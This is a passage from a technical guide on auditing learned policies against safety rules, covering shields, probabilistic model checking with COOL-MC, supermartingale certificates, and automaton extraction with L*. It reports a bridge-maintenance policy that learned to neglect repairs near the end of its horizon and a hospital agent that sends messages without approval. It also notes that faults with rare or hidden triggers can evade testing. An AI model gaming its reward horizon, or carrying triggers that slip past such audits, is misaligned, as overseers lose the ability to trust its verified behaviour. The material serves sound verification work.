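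The same automaton should keep running afterwards, with an alarm attached. The construction in that paper counts a state as winning for the agent once the environment violates the model, because the shield guarantees safety only in environments that fit the model. Every action then keeps the agent in a winning state, so the shield stops blocking anything. If the obstacle suddenly moves towards the vehicle, a shield built this way would permit full acceleration. An auditor should check what the deployed shield does at that point and whether a separate emergency response takes over.

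Some newer shields learn part of the model from data. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates the probabilities while the agent is learning and updates the shield as the estimates improve. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes a shield that works for a range of probabilities consistent with the data, and gives a confidence level for the guarantee holding in the real environment. Both reduce the risk from badly guessed probabilities. The adaptive method still takes the list of states and possible transitions as given, so it could learn how often the brakes slip but not that a pedestrian might step onto the road. Its permissions also change, so the log has to show which version of the shield was in force at each choice.

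## Checking a learned policy when a model of its environment exists

A shield restricts a policy's actions, but the policy still chooses among those that remain, and many systems run without a shield. If a model of the environment exists, a program can calculate before deployment how likely the policy is to break a rule. The model has to be a Markov decision process, which lists the states of the environment, the actions available in each state, and the probability of each next state after each action.

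### From a model and a policy to a probability

A Markov decision process leaves the choice of actions open. Once a policy has fixed every choice, only chance remains, and the result is the induced Markov chain. To check the policy against a rule, a program builds this chain and runs the rule's automaton alongside it:

1. Pair the model's initial state with the automaton's starting state.
2. Query the policy in that state and record the action it chooses, or the probability of each action if it chooses at random. If a shield is in service, record the action that the shield lets through.
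3. For each recorded action, add every possible next state with its probability, and move the automaton on the letter that the labelling function gives to that step.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every new pair until no new pairs appear.
5. Compute the probability of reaching a pair in which the automaton is in *violated*.

These pairs make up the product. Let π(a | x) be the probability that the policy chooses action a in state x, P(y | x, a) the probability that y follows, L(x, a, y) the letter for that step, and δ the automaton's transition function. The probability of moving from the pair (x, q) to the pair (y, q′) is then

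$$P\big((x,q),(y,q')\big)=\sum_{a\,:\;\delta(q,\,L(x,a,y))=q'}\pi(a\mid x)\,P(y\mid x,a).$$

The automaton is needed because the model's state may not record what the rule depends on. For example, the hospital's system can be in the same state whether or not a read still awaits approval, and only the automaton's state distinguishes the two cases.

For step 5, let p(z) be the probability of a violation from the pair z. It is 1 if the automaton is already in *violated* and 0 if no path leads there. For every other pair,

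$$p(z)=\sum_{z'}P(z,z')\,p(z').$$

This gives one linear equation per pair. The program has to find the pairs where p = 0 first, because a pair that only leads back to itself would otherwise give the equation p = p, which any number satisfies.

### The risk of breaking Rule B

Suppose the hospital grants every request for approval at once. After a read, the policy seeks approval with probability 0.90, sends a message immediately with probability 0.02, and does something else with probability 0.08, which leaves it in the same state. If p is the chance that a read ends in a violation, then

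$$p = 0.90\cdot 0 + 0.02\cdot 1 + 0.08\,p,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{0.02}{0.92}\approx 2.2\%.$$

The result is slightly above 2% because each irrelevant action gives the policy another opportunity to send too early.

Over 100 independent reads, the chance of at least one violation is $1-(1-0.0217)^{100}$, or about 89%. This chance keeps growing with more reads, as it does with repeated risky actions under a shield, so a risk figure should state the number of reads or the period of time it covers. The risk also depends on whether the reads are independent. If a setting chosen at the start of the day decided the outcome of all 100 reads together, the chance of any violation that day would be only 2.2%, although the average number of violations would be the same.

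An auditor should also ask whether the checker used the policy's probabilities or only its most likely action. Some tools assume that a policy always chooses the same action in the same state. Such a tool would treat this policy as always requesting approval and report a risk of zero. That result would be correct only if the deployed system also always took the most likely action.

### Why guesses distort the probability

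The calculation needs a deterministic automaton. If the automaton is nondeterministic, a program may treat each choice of transition as an extra action, which must then be chosen before the outcome it depends on.

An automaton reads the toss of a fair coin. Before the toss, it can move to either of two states, one that accepts only heads and one that accepts only tails. Whichever way the coin lands, one of the two runs accepts, so the automaton accepts every trace and the true probability of acceptance is 1. In the product, however, the program must pick one of the states before the toss. Either choice succeeds half the time, so the program reports a probability of 1/2.

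The same thing happens with Rule A. For k = 2, suppose the agent reads two records in a row, and then a fair coin flip determines whether it sends a message at the third event or the fourth. The trace is r r s o or r r o s. Both break the rule, because each message comes exactly two steps after one of the reads. The automaton has to start counting at one read or the other, before the coin is flipped, so the program reports a risk of 50% when the true risk is 100%. The subset construction gives the right answer because it keeps both counts.

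Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2019) state in *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* that the value computed from the product never exceeds the true probability, and that the two are equal for deterministic automata. In their example of the largest possible error, the automaton has to guess fair coin tosses forever, so the product gives 0 where the true probability is 1.

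The error makes the policy look safer than it is if the automaton accepts violations, and more dangerous than it is if the automaton accepts traces that obey the rule. An auditor can test a tool by giving it Rule A's automaton and the two reads with the coin, and checking that it reports 1. Different minimum and maximum probabilities are another warning sign, because once the policy has fixed every action, only nondeterminism in the automaton can make them differ.

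A program can also check an induced Markov chain using a nondeterministic automaton if the automaton is unambiguous, meaning that no trace has more than one accepting run. The program can then add up the probabilities of the accepting runs instead of picking the best guess. With the coin, this gives 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. Rule A's automaton is ambiguous because r r s s has two accepting runs, and adding them would count that trace twice.

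### Automata that can guess without lowering the probability

Hahn and colleagues call an automaton "good for MDPs" if treating its nondeterministic choices as actions gives the true maximum probability of satisfying the specification in every finite Markov decision process (MDP). *A Hierarchy of Nondeterminism* (2022) describes the product of the MDP and the automaton as a game in which a player picks both the actions and the automaton's moves, while chance determines the outcomes. The automaton is good for MDPs if having to pick its moves without knowing future outcomes never lowers the player's best probability of winning.

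The earlier automaton for "only finitely many reads" has this property, although it has to guess when the last read has passed. Suppose the hospital will revoke the agent's access at some random moment. The events alone don't reveal whether another read will come. But the product also contains the model's state, so the automaton can delay its guess until the model reaches a state where access has ended. The product then gives the correct probability, 1.

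*On Good-for-MDPs Automata* (Schewe, Tang and Zhanabekova, 2022) explains why such automata work on infinite traces. With probability 1, a run of a finite Markov decision process eventually enters a part of the model that it never leaves, where the same states and choices keep recurring. The automaton then has unlimited further chances to guess correctly. Three kinds of automaton were already known to be good for MDPs: deterministic ones, history-deterministic ones, and limit-deterministic ones that meet a few extra conditions. A limit-deterministic automaton stops guessing after its first accepting transition.

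Monitors for violations benefit less from this, because a single finite trace is enough for a violation and the automaton may get only one chance to guess, as with the two reads. Schewe and colleagues construct automata with n + 2 states for which every equivalent automaton that is good for MDPs needs at least $2^n$ states. Like Rule A's automaton, these have a single accepting state that they never leave. Testing whether an automaton is good for MDPs is PSPACE-hard, and their procedure takes exponential time. For a rule such as A or B, making the automaton deterministic is therefore usually simpler. If a supplier uses a nondeterministic automaton for a rule on infinite traces, the auditor should ask which construction produced it and whether that construction guarantees that the automaton is good for MDPs.

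### Three learned policies checked with COOL-MC

The tool COOL-MC builds the Markov chain induced by a neural-network policy and passes it to Storm, a program that computes probabilities in such models. *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2025) explains that COOL-MC queries the policy for one action in each state it reaches and adds only the states that action can lead to.

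Three papers by Gross (2026) apply the tool to different policies. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* checks a policy that chooses doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure. Of the two papers whose titles begin with *COOL-MC*, one checks a policy that orders platelets for a blood bank, and the other checks a policy that allocates a maintenance budget among three bridges.

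| | Sepsis | Platelets | Bridges |
|---|---|---|---|
| States in the full model | 717 | 1,684,220 | 156,579 |
| States in the induced chain | 717 | 5,209 | 27,856 |
| Transitions in the full model | 112,821 | 20,369,593 | 50,915,203 |
| Transitions in the induced chain | 35,045 | 41,987 | 227,468 |
| Event | The patient dies | Stock runs out within 200 steps | A bridge fails within 20 years |
| Probability under the learned policy | 12.5% | 2.9% | 3.55% |
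| Lowest probability under any policy | 12.5% | About 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0 |

Exploring only the states that the policy reaches helps a great deal for platelets, but it does not reduce the number of states for sepsis because the policy reaches every state of that model. The chain for bridge failure took 51 seconds to build and check on a machine with 16 GB of memory.

The studies check events simple enough to need no separate automaton. For Rule B, an auditor could add the automaton to the model as an extra three-valued variable. COOL-MC lets the user choose which parts of the state the policy receives as input, so the auditor can hide this variable from a policy trained without it.

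The sepsis model was built from about 17,000 patient records and has 25 possible treatments at each step. The learned policy's survival rate in the model is 87.5%, which is the highest possible, and the lowest possible is 63.3%. Matching the optimum is less impressive because Gross trained the network to copy an optimal policy that Storm had already computed, and a shield then replaced every suboptimal action during further training.

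Before treating a high probability of violation as a fault in the policy, an auditor should compute the lowest probability that any policy could achieve. Even under the policy that best avoids it, 52.7% of patients reach a state with blood pressure in the lowest quarter, so a rule forbidding such states would fail for most patients under any policy.

Gross also examined which inputs the policy relies on. One method cuts one input's connections to the network, rebuilds the chain and recomputes the probability of survival. Another shuffles an input's values among the states and counts how often the chosen action changes. Both methods identified the dose of fluids over the previous four hours, which was the most important of 47 inputs in 93.4% of the states. Gross suggests that the policy may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition.

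A less worrying explanation is that the last dose may help the network distinguish between the 716 clinical states into which the model groups patients. This does no harm within the model, because survival is already optimal. It could harm real patients whose last dose and condition are not related as they were in the data, and a calculation on the same model cannot rule that out.

**Platelets.** Each day takes two steps in the model, one for the order and one for the demand, so the 2.9% risk covers 100 days. If the risk stayed constant, it would be roughly 10% over a year. In about half of the stockouts, the stock had never fallen below five units beforehand, so a low-stock monitor would give no warning.

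Removing the input for the freshest stock raised the risk of a stockout by 1,048%, while removing the input for pending orders had no effect. Gross also replaced every order of 14 units with an order of 6. The policy orders 14 units in 11.8% of the states it can reach, but the replacement only lowered the risk from 2.9% to 2.87%.

The definition of a stockout deserves more attention than any of these results. In the model, the pending order arrives in the same step that deducts the day's demand, and "stockout" means that the stock is zero after that step. A day when patients needed more platelets than the bank had does not count as a stockout if an order was on its way. The 2.9% figure may therefore be well below the risk of a shortage. An auditor who read only the probability and the word "stockout" would not notice this, and a faulty labelling function causes the same problem.

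**Bridges.** In the most revealing test, Gross made the policy's input for the year always show one of the last four years of the 20-year plan, while the model itself continued as normal. The probability of failure rose from 3.55% to 7.5%. The policy had learned to neglect maintenance towards the end, because a bridge failure after year 20 does not reduce its reward. The original property also misses this neglect, since a bridge that is close to failure in year 20 counts as a success. A property about the bridges' condition at the end of the plan would address this.

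Another analysis measured how strongly the network's output responds to small changes in each input. The output responded more to the condition of bridge 1 than to that of bridge 2, even in states where bridge 2 was in poor condition and the other two bridges were in good condition. This suggests a possible bias, but it is weaker evidence than a recomputed probability because the output can respond strongly to an input without changing the chosen action. Gross and Spieker's method calls for similar caution. It maps the neurons that tend to be active together in the states relevant to a property, which may suggest where to look but does not measure the risk.

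The three studies have several limits. COOL-MC needs a finite set of actions and a policy whose choice depends only on the current state. If the hospital's agent reacts to something it read an hour ago, the modeller has to add that information to the state, which enlarges the model. The sepsis data come from 2001 to 2012, and Gross repeats the warning from the sepsis model's creators that the model should not guide medical practice. The bridge model uses artificial probabilities and assumes that inspectors always rate a bridge correctly. Gross argues that a small model can still expose faults in a policy, such as the neglect near the end of the plan, that may carry over to similar environments. The argument is reasonable for finding faults, but a low probability in an artificial model is not evidence that a real bridge is safe.

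### Certificates for continuous systems

A temperature or a position can take infinitely many values, so a program cannot visit every state. It can instead look for a certificate, a function V that assigns a number to each state and meets three conditions:

- V is never negative.
- V is at least 1 in every state where the rule is broken.
- From every other state, the expected value of V after one step is no higher than its present value.

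A quantity that meets the third condition is called a supermartingale. The certificate proves that the probability of ever breaking the rule is at most the value of V at the starting state, because the average of V cannot rise above that value and V reaches at least 1 on every run that breaks the rule.

The check is simple for Rule B. For a single read, V can be set to 0.05 in *approval needed*, 1 in *violated* and 0 after the approval. The expected value of V one step after *approval needed* is 0.02 × 1 + 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.024, which is below 0.05, so the risk is at most 5%. The true risk is 2.2%. A certificate's upper limit may be loose, but anyone can check it without solving the equations.

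For a continuous example, suppose a controller keeps a hospital refrigerator near its target temperature. At each step, the error either halves or grows by a fifth, with equal probability. The rule is broken if the error reaches 10 degrees, and it starts at one degree. With e for the error, a tool could try powers of e/10:

| V | Expected value after one step | Proven limit on the risk |
|---|---|---|
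| e/10 | 0.85 V | 10% |
| (e/10)² | 0.845 V | 1% |
| (e/10)³ | 0.927 V | 0.1% |
| (e/10)⁴ | 1.068 V | None, because V rises on average |

One line of arithmetic covers infinitely many temperatures. The fourth power fails, so this function doesn't show whether the controller is safe.

Rules with no bad prefixes, such as "if reads go on forever, so do approvals", need a different certificate. The rules that automata on infinite traces can express are called omega-regular. Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2024), in *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales*, introduced the first supermartingale certificates for this whole class. For the rule about reads and approvals, the idea is to find a non-negative function that satisfies

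$$\mathbb{E}[V(\text{next state})]\;\le\; V(\text{state})-\varepsilon\cdot[\text{read}]+M\cdot[\text{approval}],$$

where the brackets are 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise, and ε and M are positive constants. V falls on average by at least ε at every read and can rise on average only at an approval. Since it can never drop below zero, endless reads with only finitely many approvals have probability 0.

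That certificate proves only that a rule holds with probability 1. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) presents one that also works for probabilities below 1. This certificate assigns values to the product of the system and a limit-deterministic automaton, so the restrictions on guessing matter here too.

In both methods, a program finds the function by taking a template, a polynomial with unknown coefficients, and searching for values that make the inequalities true in every state. An auditor doesn't need to trust that search, because a separate program can check the finished polynomial. This check still covers infinitely many states, so it requires a proof that the inequalities hold everywhere, and testing sample points is not enough.

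Henzinger and colleagues automate the search for a certificate when polynomial inequalities can describe the system and its controller, and they report solving tasks that earlier supermartingale methods could not. The search is much harder for systems with many variables. A general polynomial of degree 4 has 35 coefficients with three variables and 1,001 with ten, and the search may need a separate polynomial for each state of the automaton. Polynomial inequalities can in principle describe a neural network built from linear pieces, but the number of pieces can grow enormously with the network's size. If a supplier presents a certificate for a large network, the auditor should ask whether it covers the network itself or a simpler approximation.

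### When the model is wrong

Both the induced chain and the certificate give results about the model. In the calculation for Rule B, the hospital granted every request at once. Suppose it grants each request only with probability g, and the policy behaves as before while it waits. The risk per read becomes

$$\frac{0.02}{0.02+0.90\,g}.$$

| Probability g that a request succeeds | Risk per read | Risk over 100 independent reads |
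|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2% | 89% |
| 0.9 | 2.4% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 4.3% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 18% | Almost 100% |

Every row uses the same policy. To vary a probability in this way, the auditor changes only the model, then rebuilds the chain and recomputes the result. Rebuilding is necessary because a transition that previously had probability zero may now lead to new states. The range of values to try should come from data. If the hospital granted 90 of 100 requests, a 95% confidence interval for g runs from about 0.83 to 0.94, and the risk per read stays between 2.3% and 2.6% across that interval.

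In this case the lowest g gives the highest risk, so it is enough to test the ends of the range. With several uncertain probabilities, the worst combination may not be at the ends of their ranges, and changing them one at a time can miss it. A checker can then let an opponent choose the probabilities within their ranges, as some shields do. Gross suggests varying the demand for platelets to test the ordering policy against seasonal changes or a pandemic. In the bridge study, he varied the budget from 9 to 11 units, and the chance of using it up stayed below three in a million. This tests the effect of a spending limit but does not test the guessed rates at which the bridges decay.

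Varying the model's numbers does not help if the model omits a variable that affects the risk. Suppose approvers grant 95% of requests during the day and 5% at night, and half of all reads happen at night. The average grant rate is 50%, which gives a risk of 4.3% per read. The true risk is 2.3% by day and 31% by night, or about 17% overall. No value of g close to the average gives 17%, so the model needs a variable for the time of day.

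An auditor can find such errors in logs. As with a shield's model, any logged step that is impossible in the model proves the model wrong. To find other errors, the auditor should compare logged frequencies with the model's predictions, starting with common events, because violations are too rare to give an early warning. With g = 1, the model predicts that about 80 of 1,000 reads will be followed first by an irrelevant action. If the log contains 150, the difference is far too large to be due to chance. To find out whether the difference comes from the policy or the environment, the auditor can query the policy directly in those states and compare its outputs with the probabilities in the model.

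The auditor should also split the frequencies by what happened earlier. A Markov decision process assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and action. If a request is much less likely to succeed after two refusals than after none, the state is missing information. In the hospital's log, refusals would come in clusters, so this comparison would reveal the effect of the night shift even if nobody had thought of it.

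Some of the model's probabilities are based on too little data to test. The sepsis model has 716 clinical states and 25 treatments, which makes 17,900 combinations to estimate from about 17,000 patients. Each patient contributes several decisions, but doctors choose some treatments far more often than others. A policy optimised against the model may prefer a rare treatment because a few lucky outcomes made it look good. The auditor should therefore check how often the data contain the policy's chosen action in each state that contributes much to the result.

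## Checking a learned policy through queries and tests alone

Many policies run in environments that nobody has modelled, and a supplier may refuse to release the policy's network. An auditor can often still give the policy a trace and observe what it does next. A program can learn a surrogate automaton from enough of these responses, and the auditor can check the automaton instead of the policy. The auditor can also skip the surrogate, run the policy many times and count the violations.

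### How L* learns an automaton

L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987, learns a deterministic automaton from two kinds of query. A membership query presents the system with one trace and records the response. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton matches the system on every trace. If it doesn't, the answer must include a counterexample, a trace on which the two differ.

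Suppose a learned policy handles requests to send messages out of the hospital. Staff open the records and approvers grant the approvals, so the policy controls only whether a message goes out. In each membership query, the auditor presents a trace, adds a request to send, and records whether the policy sends or refuses. Under Rule B, the policy should refuse whenever a read still awaits approval. This policy has a fault unknown to the auditor. It refuses after a read, but sends again once two irrelevant events have followed that read, whether or not the read has been approved.

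L* keeps the responses in an observation table. The upper rows are traces that lead to different states, and the lower rows extend each of these traces by one event. The columns are continuations, which L* inserts between the trace and the request. At first the only column is the empty continuation.

1. L* queries the empty trace and its four extensions. The policy refuses after r and sends after the empty trace, s, a and o.
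2. No upper row has the response "refuses" yet, so r moves up. L* queries r r, r s, r a and r o, and the policy sends only after r a.
3. Every lower row now matches an upper row, so L* can propose an automaton with one state per upper row. It has two states, which correspond exactly to *clear* and *approval needed*. After nine queries, the policy looks faultless.
4. The equivalence query returns the counterexample r o o. The automaton predicts a refusal, but the policy sends.
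5. The automaton treats r and r o as the same state, yet one more o leads to a refusal after r and to a message after r o. L* therefore adds the continuation o as a second column.
6. The row for r o now differs from both upper rows, so it moves up and becomes a third state. L* queries its extensions, and every lower row has a match again.

| Trace | Request at once | Request after one more o | State |
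|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Sends | Sends | First |
| r | Refuses | Refuses | Second |
| r o | Refuses | Sends | Third |
| s, a, o, r a, r o a, r o o | Sends | Sends | First |
| r r, r s, r o r | Refuses | Refuses | Second |
| r o s | Refuses | Sends | Third |

After 23 different membership queries, the new automaton describes the policy exactly, including its fault. If a finite automaton can describe the system and every query is answered correctly, L* always returns the smallest deterministic automaton for that system. The number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample.

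L* requires that the auditor can reset the policy and that the policy always responds to the same trace in the same way. A policy that chooses at random fails the second condition. If the supplier discloses the probabilities, the auditor can instead query whether the chance of sending exceeds some limit, such as 1%.

### Random tests in place of the equivalence query

A program can compare two known automata exactly, but no such comparison exists for a neural network. A recurrent network reads a sequence one event at a time and stores what it remembers as a list of numbers, its internal state. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) covers the result that no algorithm can decide in general whether a recurrent network accepts any sequence at all. An exact equivalence query would decide this by comparing the network with an automaton that accepts nothing, so no algorithm can answer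 such queries in general. Real networks have finitely many internal states because they store numbers with limited precision, but 100 numbers of 32 bits each allow up to $2^{3200}$ states, too many to check one by one.

Angluin's own substitute was random testing. The program draws traces at random, runs each on the policy and the proposed automaton, and accepts the automaton if they agree on all of them. For the i-th equivalence query, da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata Applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, use

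$$n_i=\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta}+i\ln 2\right)$$

samples, where ε is the tolerated error and 1 − δ the confidence. For an error of 0.01 and a confidence of 0.95, the first query needs 369 samples, the second 439 and the tenth 993.

The formula for $n_i$ limits the chance of accepting a wrong automaton. If the automaton is wrong on at least a fraction ε of the traces, the probability that n random traces include none of these errors is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n \le e^{-\varepsilon n}$. With $n_i$ samples at the $i$-th equivalence query, this is at most $\delta/2^i$. Because the bound halves with each query, the total chance that L* accepts such an automaton never exceeds δ, however many queries it makes.

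The guarantee holds only for the distribution that produced the samples. A policy with a milder version of the fault might send without approval only after ten irrelevant events instead of two. L* again first proposes the faultless two-state automaton. If the sampler picks the four letters with equal probability, the policy and this automaton differ on about one long trace in 118,000, so 369 samples miss the fault 99.7% of the time. In a hospital where 97% of events are irrelevant and the other three kinds make up 1% each, they differ on about 41% of long traces, far above the 1% error bound that the automaton meets under equal-probability sampling.

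The length of the sampled traces can matter as much as the symbols in them. In *RNN Generalization to Omega-Regular Languages*, Pert, Alrajeh and Russo (2025) trained recurrent networks on 27 temporal logic rules, whose automata had between 3 and 105 states. The training sequences had at most 64 symbols. On sequences of up to 512 symbols, 25 networks remained perfect or nearly perfect. The other two made no errors at the trained lengths, so an auditor who sampled only traces of up to 64 symbols would have passed both. On longer sequences, their accuracy began to fall at about 300 and 345 symbols and dropped to chance.

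### Searching the network's internal state

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) introduced query-based extraction from recurrent networks in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*. Researchers had extracted automata from such networks since the 1990s by first dividing the internal states into fixed regions. Weiss and colleagues instead used L* and adjusted the regions while searching for counterexamples, so their method needs access to the network's internal state.

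At first, all of the network's internal states belong to one region. The regions serve as the states of a second, rough automaton, which a program explores alongside L*'s proposed automaton. Suppose two traces lead to the same region but to different states of L*'s automaton. Because L*'s automaton is always minimal, some continuation is accepted from one of those states and rejected from the other. The program appends this continuation to both traces and runs them through the network. If the network classifies either one differently from L*'s automaton, the program has found a counterexample. Otherwise the region was too coarse, and the program splits it. The search ends when the two automata match, although both may still differ from the network.

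The method recovered the correct automaton for each of seven standard regular languages with at most five states, taking under two seconds each time. In 54 experiments with randomly generated automata, each limited to 30 seconds, it recovered the exact target language in 36. In one of the other 18, it stopped too early and returned a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly.

Auditors can learn more from two harder cases, in which Weiss and colleagues trained networks to recognise balanced parentheses. No finite automaton can do this at every nesting depth. Each counterexample extended the surrogate automaton by one level, and it handled eight levels within 400 seconds. When random tests replaced the guided search, L* reached only two levels for one network and three for the other. The guided search also found an unbalanced string that one network accepted, although that network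 had made no errors on about 44,600 training examples.

The other case was a network that recognised simple email addresses and scored perfectly on 40,000 training and 2,000 test examples. The search found within seconds that it accepted `25.net`, which has no @ sign. Random testing found no further counterexample in 400 seconds. An extraction can give an auditor usable findings even when it fails to produce a useful surrogate. Here the surrogate had grown to 134 states when the time ran out, and its accuracy on the training examples was close to chance.

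### Checking the rule while learning

If the auditor cares about only one rule, there is no need to learn the whole policy first. Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020), in *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, check each automaton that L* proposes against the rule straight away:

1. Take the current automaton from L* and compare it exactly with the rule's automaton.
2. If it breaks the rule, run the offending trace on the network. If the network breaks the rule too, report the trace and stop. If not, return the trace to L* as a counterexample.
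3. If it obeys the rule, draw random traces and look for one that the network accepts and the automaton rejects. Return any such trace to L*. If there is none, report that the network satisfies the rule.

The hospital's policy "accepts" a trace if it sends a message after it. The first automaton obeys Rule B, and the random tests then find a trace such as r o o. The second automaton predicts a message after r o o, and running the policy confirms this. In this small example, the random test had already found a violation. The published procedure only returns such a trace to L*, so an auditor should also check it against the rule directly.

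The auditor can then use the surrogate to find how far the fault extends. After r o o, another irrelevant event leaves both the surrogate and Rule B's automaton in the same states as before, so it forms a loop. The surrogate therefore predicts violations on r o o o s, r o o o o s and so on, each of which the auditor can test. Khmelnitsky and colleagues automated this step. For each loop along a counterexample, they tested 1 to 100 repetitions on the network and reported a "faulty flow" if more than 20 of them broke the rule. A reported flow may therefore include many repetitions that cause no violation.

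They trained 30 networks on random automata with up to 30 states and five letters, and checked 138 specifications with a ten-minute limit for each. They compared their method with plain random testing and with extracting a complete surrogate before checking it. They set both the error tolerance and the allowed chance of being wrong to 0.0005.

| | Random testing | Complete extraction first | Property-directed verification |
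|---|---|---|---|
| Specifications with a confirmed violation | 122 | 30 | 109 |
| Average time | 92 s | 444 s | 21 s |
| Average length of the violating trace | 111 | 7 | 11 |
| Average membership queries | 286,063 | 3,701,916 | 28,318 |

The method found faulty flows for 81 of its 109 counterexamples. Its final surrogates had 26 states on average, compared with 319 for complete extraction. Random testing found violations for 13 more specifications, but its traces were ten times as long (111 events compared with 11), so an engineer would have more trouble finding the cause.

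The difference in speed between the first and last columns may be largely due to the sample size used for random testing. The printed formula requires about 16.6 million samples for a clean result. At the measured speed this takes about an hour and a half, so the 16 specifications without a finding probably all ran into the ten-minute limit. Those timeouts would account for about 70 of the 92 seconds. About 15,200 samples are enough for a clean result with the same error and confidence, and would take five seconds. The formula also swaps the error and confidence parameters, which made no difference here because both had the same value.

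A second experiment suggests the same. On seven networks that recognise chains of contact between people, random testing took 0.48 seconds on average and property-directed verification took 0.41. The violating traces again differed in length, averaging 13.1 for random testing and 2 for verification.

### Confirmed violations and clean surrogates

Rule B must hold on every trace, so one violation refutes it. If the policy itself sends a message after r o o, the violation stands regardless of why the auditor tried that trace or how poorly the surrogate fits elsewhere. The auditor has to confirm the violation on the deployed version of the policy, using a trace that can occur in service. L* also queries traces such as r s, which this policy would never produce because it would have refused the message.

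A surrogate that satisfies the specification is much weaker evidence about the policy than a confirmed counterexample. The surrogate is the simplest automaton that fits the policy's responses to finitely many traces, and it may differ from the policy on other traces. Khmelnitsky and colleagues prove that any counterexample their method reports is always a real error of the network. When the method reports "satisfied", they prove only that, with the chosen confidence, the probability of drawing a violating trace from the sampled distribution is below a chosen threshold ε.

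da Silva and Yovine's results show how misleading a clean surrogate can be. They studied a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, that had learned to recognise balanced brackets. Their tree automata can follow nested structure, which finite automata cannot do at every depth. An earlier learning method had treated every unbalanced string as rejected without querying the network. With this restriction, they obtained a two-state surrogate after 136 queries, and it led to exactly the right grammar for balanced brackets. They then let the learner query unbalanced strings too. The network accepted 9,535 of 12,001 such queries, and the surrogate grew to 53 states and needed 13,594 queries in total.

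The learner chose those strings, so 9,535 out of 12,001 is not an estimate of the network's error rate. But each accepted string is still an error, and the first surrogate showed none of them. An auditor who receives a surrogate that shows no errors should therefore ask which traces the learner never tried on the policy.

### Testing without a surrogate

For plain testing, the auditor runs the policy where it will work, or in a faithful copy, and uses a monitor to check each run. If the true rate of violations were 1% or more, n independent runs would all be clean with probability at most $0.99^n$. This falls below 5% at n = 299. So 299 clean runs support a violation rate below 1% at 95% confidence. In general, n clean runs support a rate below

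$$1-\delta^{1/n}$$

with confidence 1 − δ. The 300 records that test a labelling function and the 3,000 braking attempts that test a shield's model come from the same formula.

The bound holds only if the auditor fixes the number of runs in advance. A policy with a violation rate of exactly 1% passes a batch of 299 runs about 5% of the time. If the auditor dismisses each violation as a fluke and starts a new batch, the policy has a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten batches. For the same reason, L* needs a larger sample for each successive equivalence query. An auditor who wants to allow for one violation should plan 473 runs from the start.

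The runs must also give the policy an opportunity to break the rule. If only 30 of the 299 sessions contain a read followed by a request to send, the test supports a violation rate below about 9.5% for such sessions. The 1% figure still holds for sessions overall, but only while reads remain equally rare.

| | Plain testing | Property-directed verification |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor needs | Runs of the policy and a monitor | A policy that the auditor can reset and present with any trace |
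| What a violation looks like | A trace from ordinary operation, often long | A short trace, often with a loop that predicts more violations |
| What a clean result supports | A limit on the rate of violations in runs like those tested | A limit on the probability of a violation among traces like those sampled |
| What else the auditor gets | Realistic data on how often each situation arises | A surrogate that suggests which traces to try next |

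The third row contains almost the same statement twice. Learning a surrogate doesn't make a clean result stronger, because the guarantee comes entirely from the random tests at the end. If those tests use artificial traces, the result may be less useful than 299 ordinary sessions. Learning a surrogate is worth the effort when the auditor expects to find faults and wants to understand them.

### Rare triggers, unlimited memory and large alphabets

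A fault with a rare trigger can escape both methods. For short triggers, the auditor can try every trace up to some length, as with a monitor whose code is unavailable. With four letters, there are 87,380 traces of one to eight events. The policy that sends after a read and ten irrelevant events would still pass all of these, and the auditor would have to try all 5.6 million traces of up to eleven events to find it. Sampling from several distributions, including one based on real logs, takes less work but doesn't give the same certainty.

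Some triggers depend on details that the alphabet leaves out. To query r, the auditor has to open a particular record. If the policy behaves differently when a record contains a certain phrase, a surrogate learned with one dummy record will not show this, however many traces the auditor tries. The auditor therefore needs to test each letter with many different concrete examples. If the policy's responses depend on which example is used, the letters are too coarse.

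Another objection is that there may be no finite automaton that describes the policy. A recurrent network can count, for example, and L* then keeps adding states until it runs out of time. This matters less for finding violations, because a counterexample confirmed on the policy is valid however the policy behaves elsewhere. On the seven contact networks, complete extraction took about 11 minutes on average and produced surrogates with 124 states, while property-directed verification needed only two states to find a violation in each. If the policy obeys the rule, there is no violation to end the search early, and the auditor may be left with only the random tests. Tree automata are an alternative if the behaviour is nested. Da Silva and Yovine applied this approach to 15 artificial languages with nested structure, and the resulting automata had at most four states.

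L* needs more queries when the alphabet is large because it tries every letter from every state. For n states and k letters it may need about $n^2k$ queries. Learning a surrogate with 26 states and four letters takes at most about 2,700 queries, or an hour and a half at two seconds each. If the letters are instead the 1,024 combinations of ten propositions, learning a surrogate with 26 states could take 16 days. When the events are numbers, the alphabet is practically infinite.

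Grouping numbers into intervals makes the alphabet finite. Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025), in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, do this with passive learning, which works from recorded runs and makes no queries. Their program arranges the runs in a tree, merges nodes at which the network's internal states are similar, and labels the transitions with intervals. They tested it on the seven small languages that Weiss and colleagues had used and on seven versions with decimal numbers as input. The automata had at most four states and matched the networks on all the test data. The decimal versions are easier than one might expect with an infinite alphabet, because each rule depends only on whether a number lies between −10 and 0 or between 0 and 10. Slimi and colleagues acknowledge that their automata can in general accept sequences that the network rejects,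 and can also reject sequences that it accepts if there are too few recorded runs.

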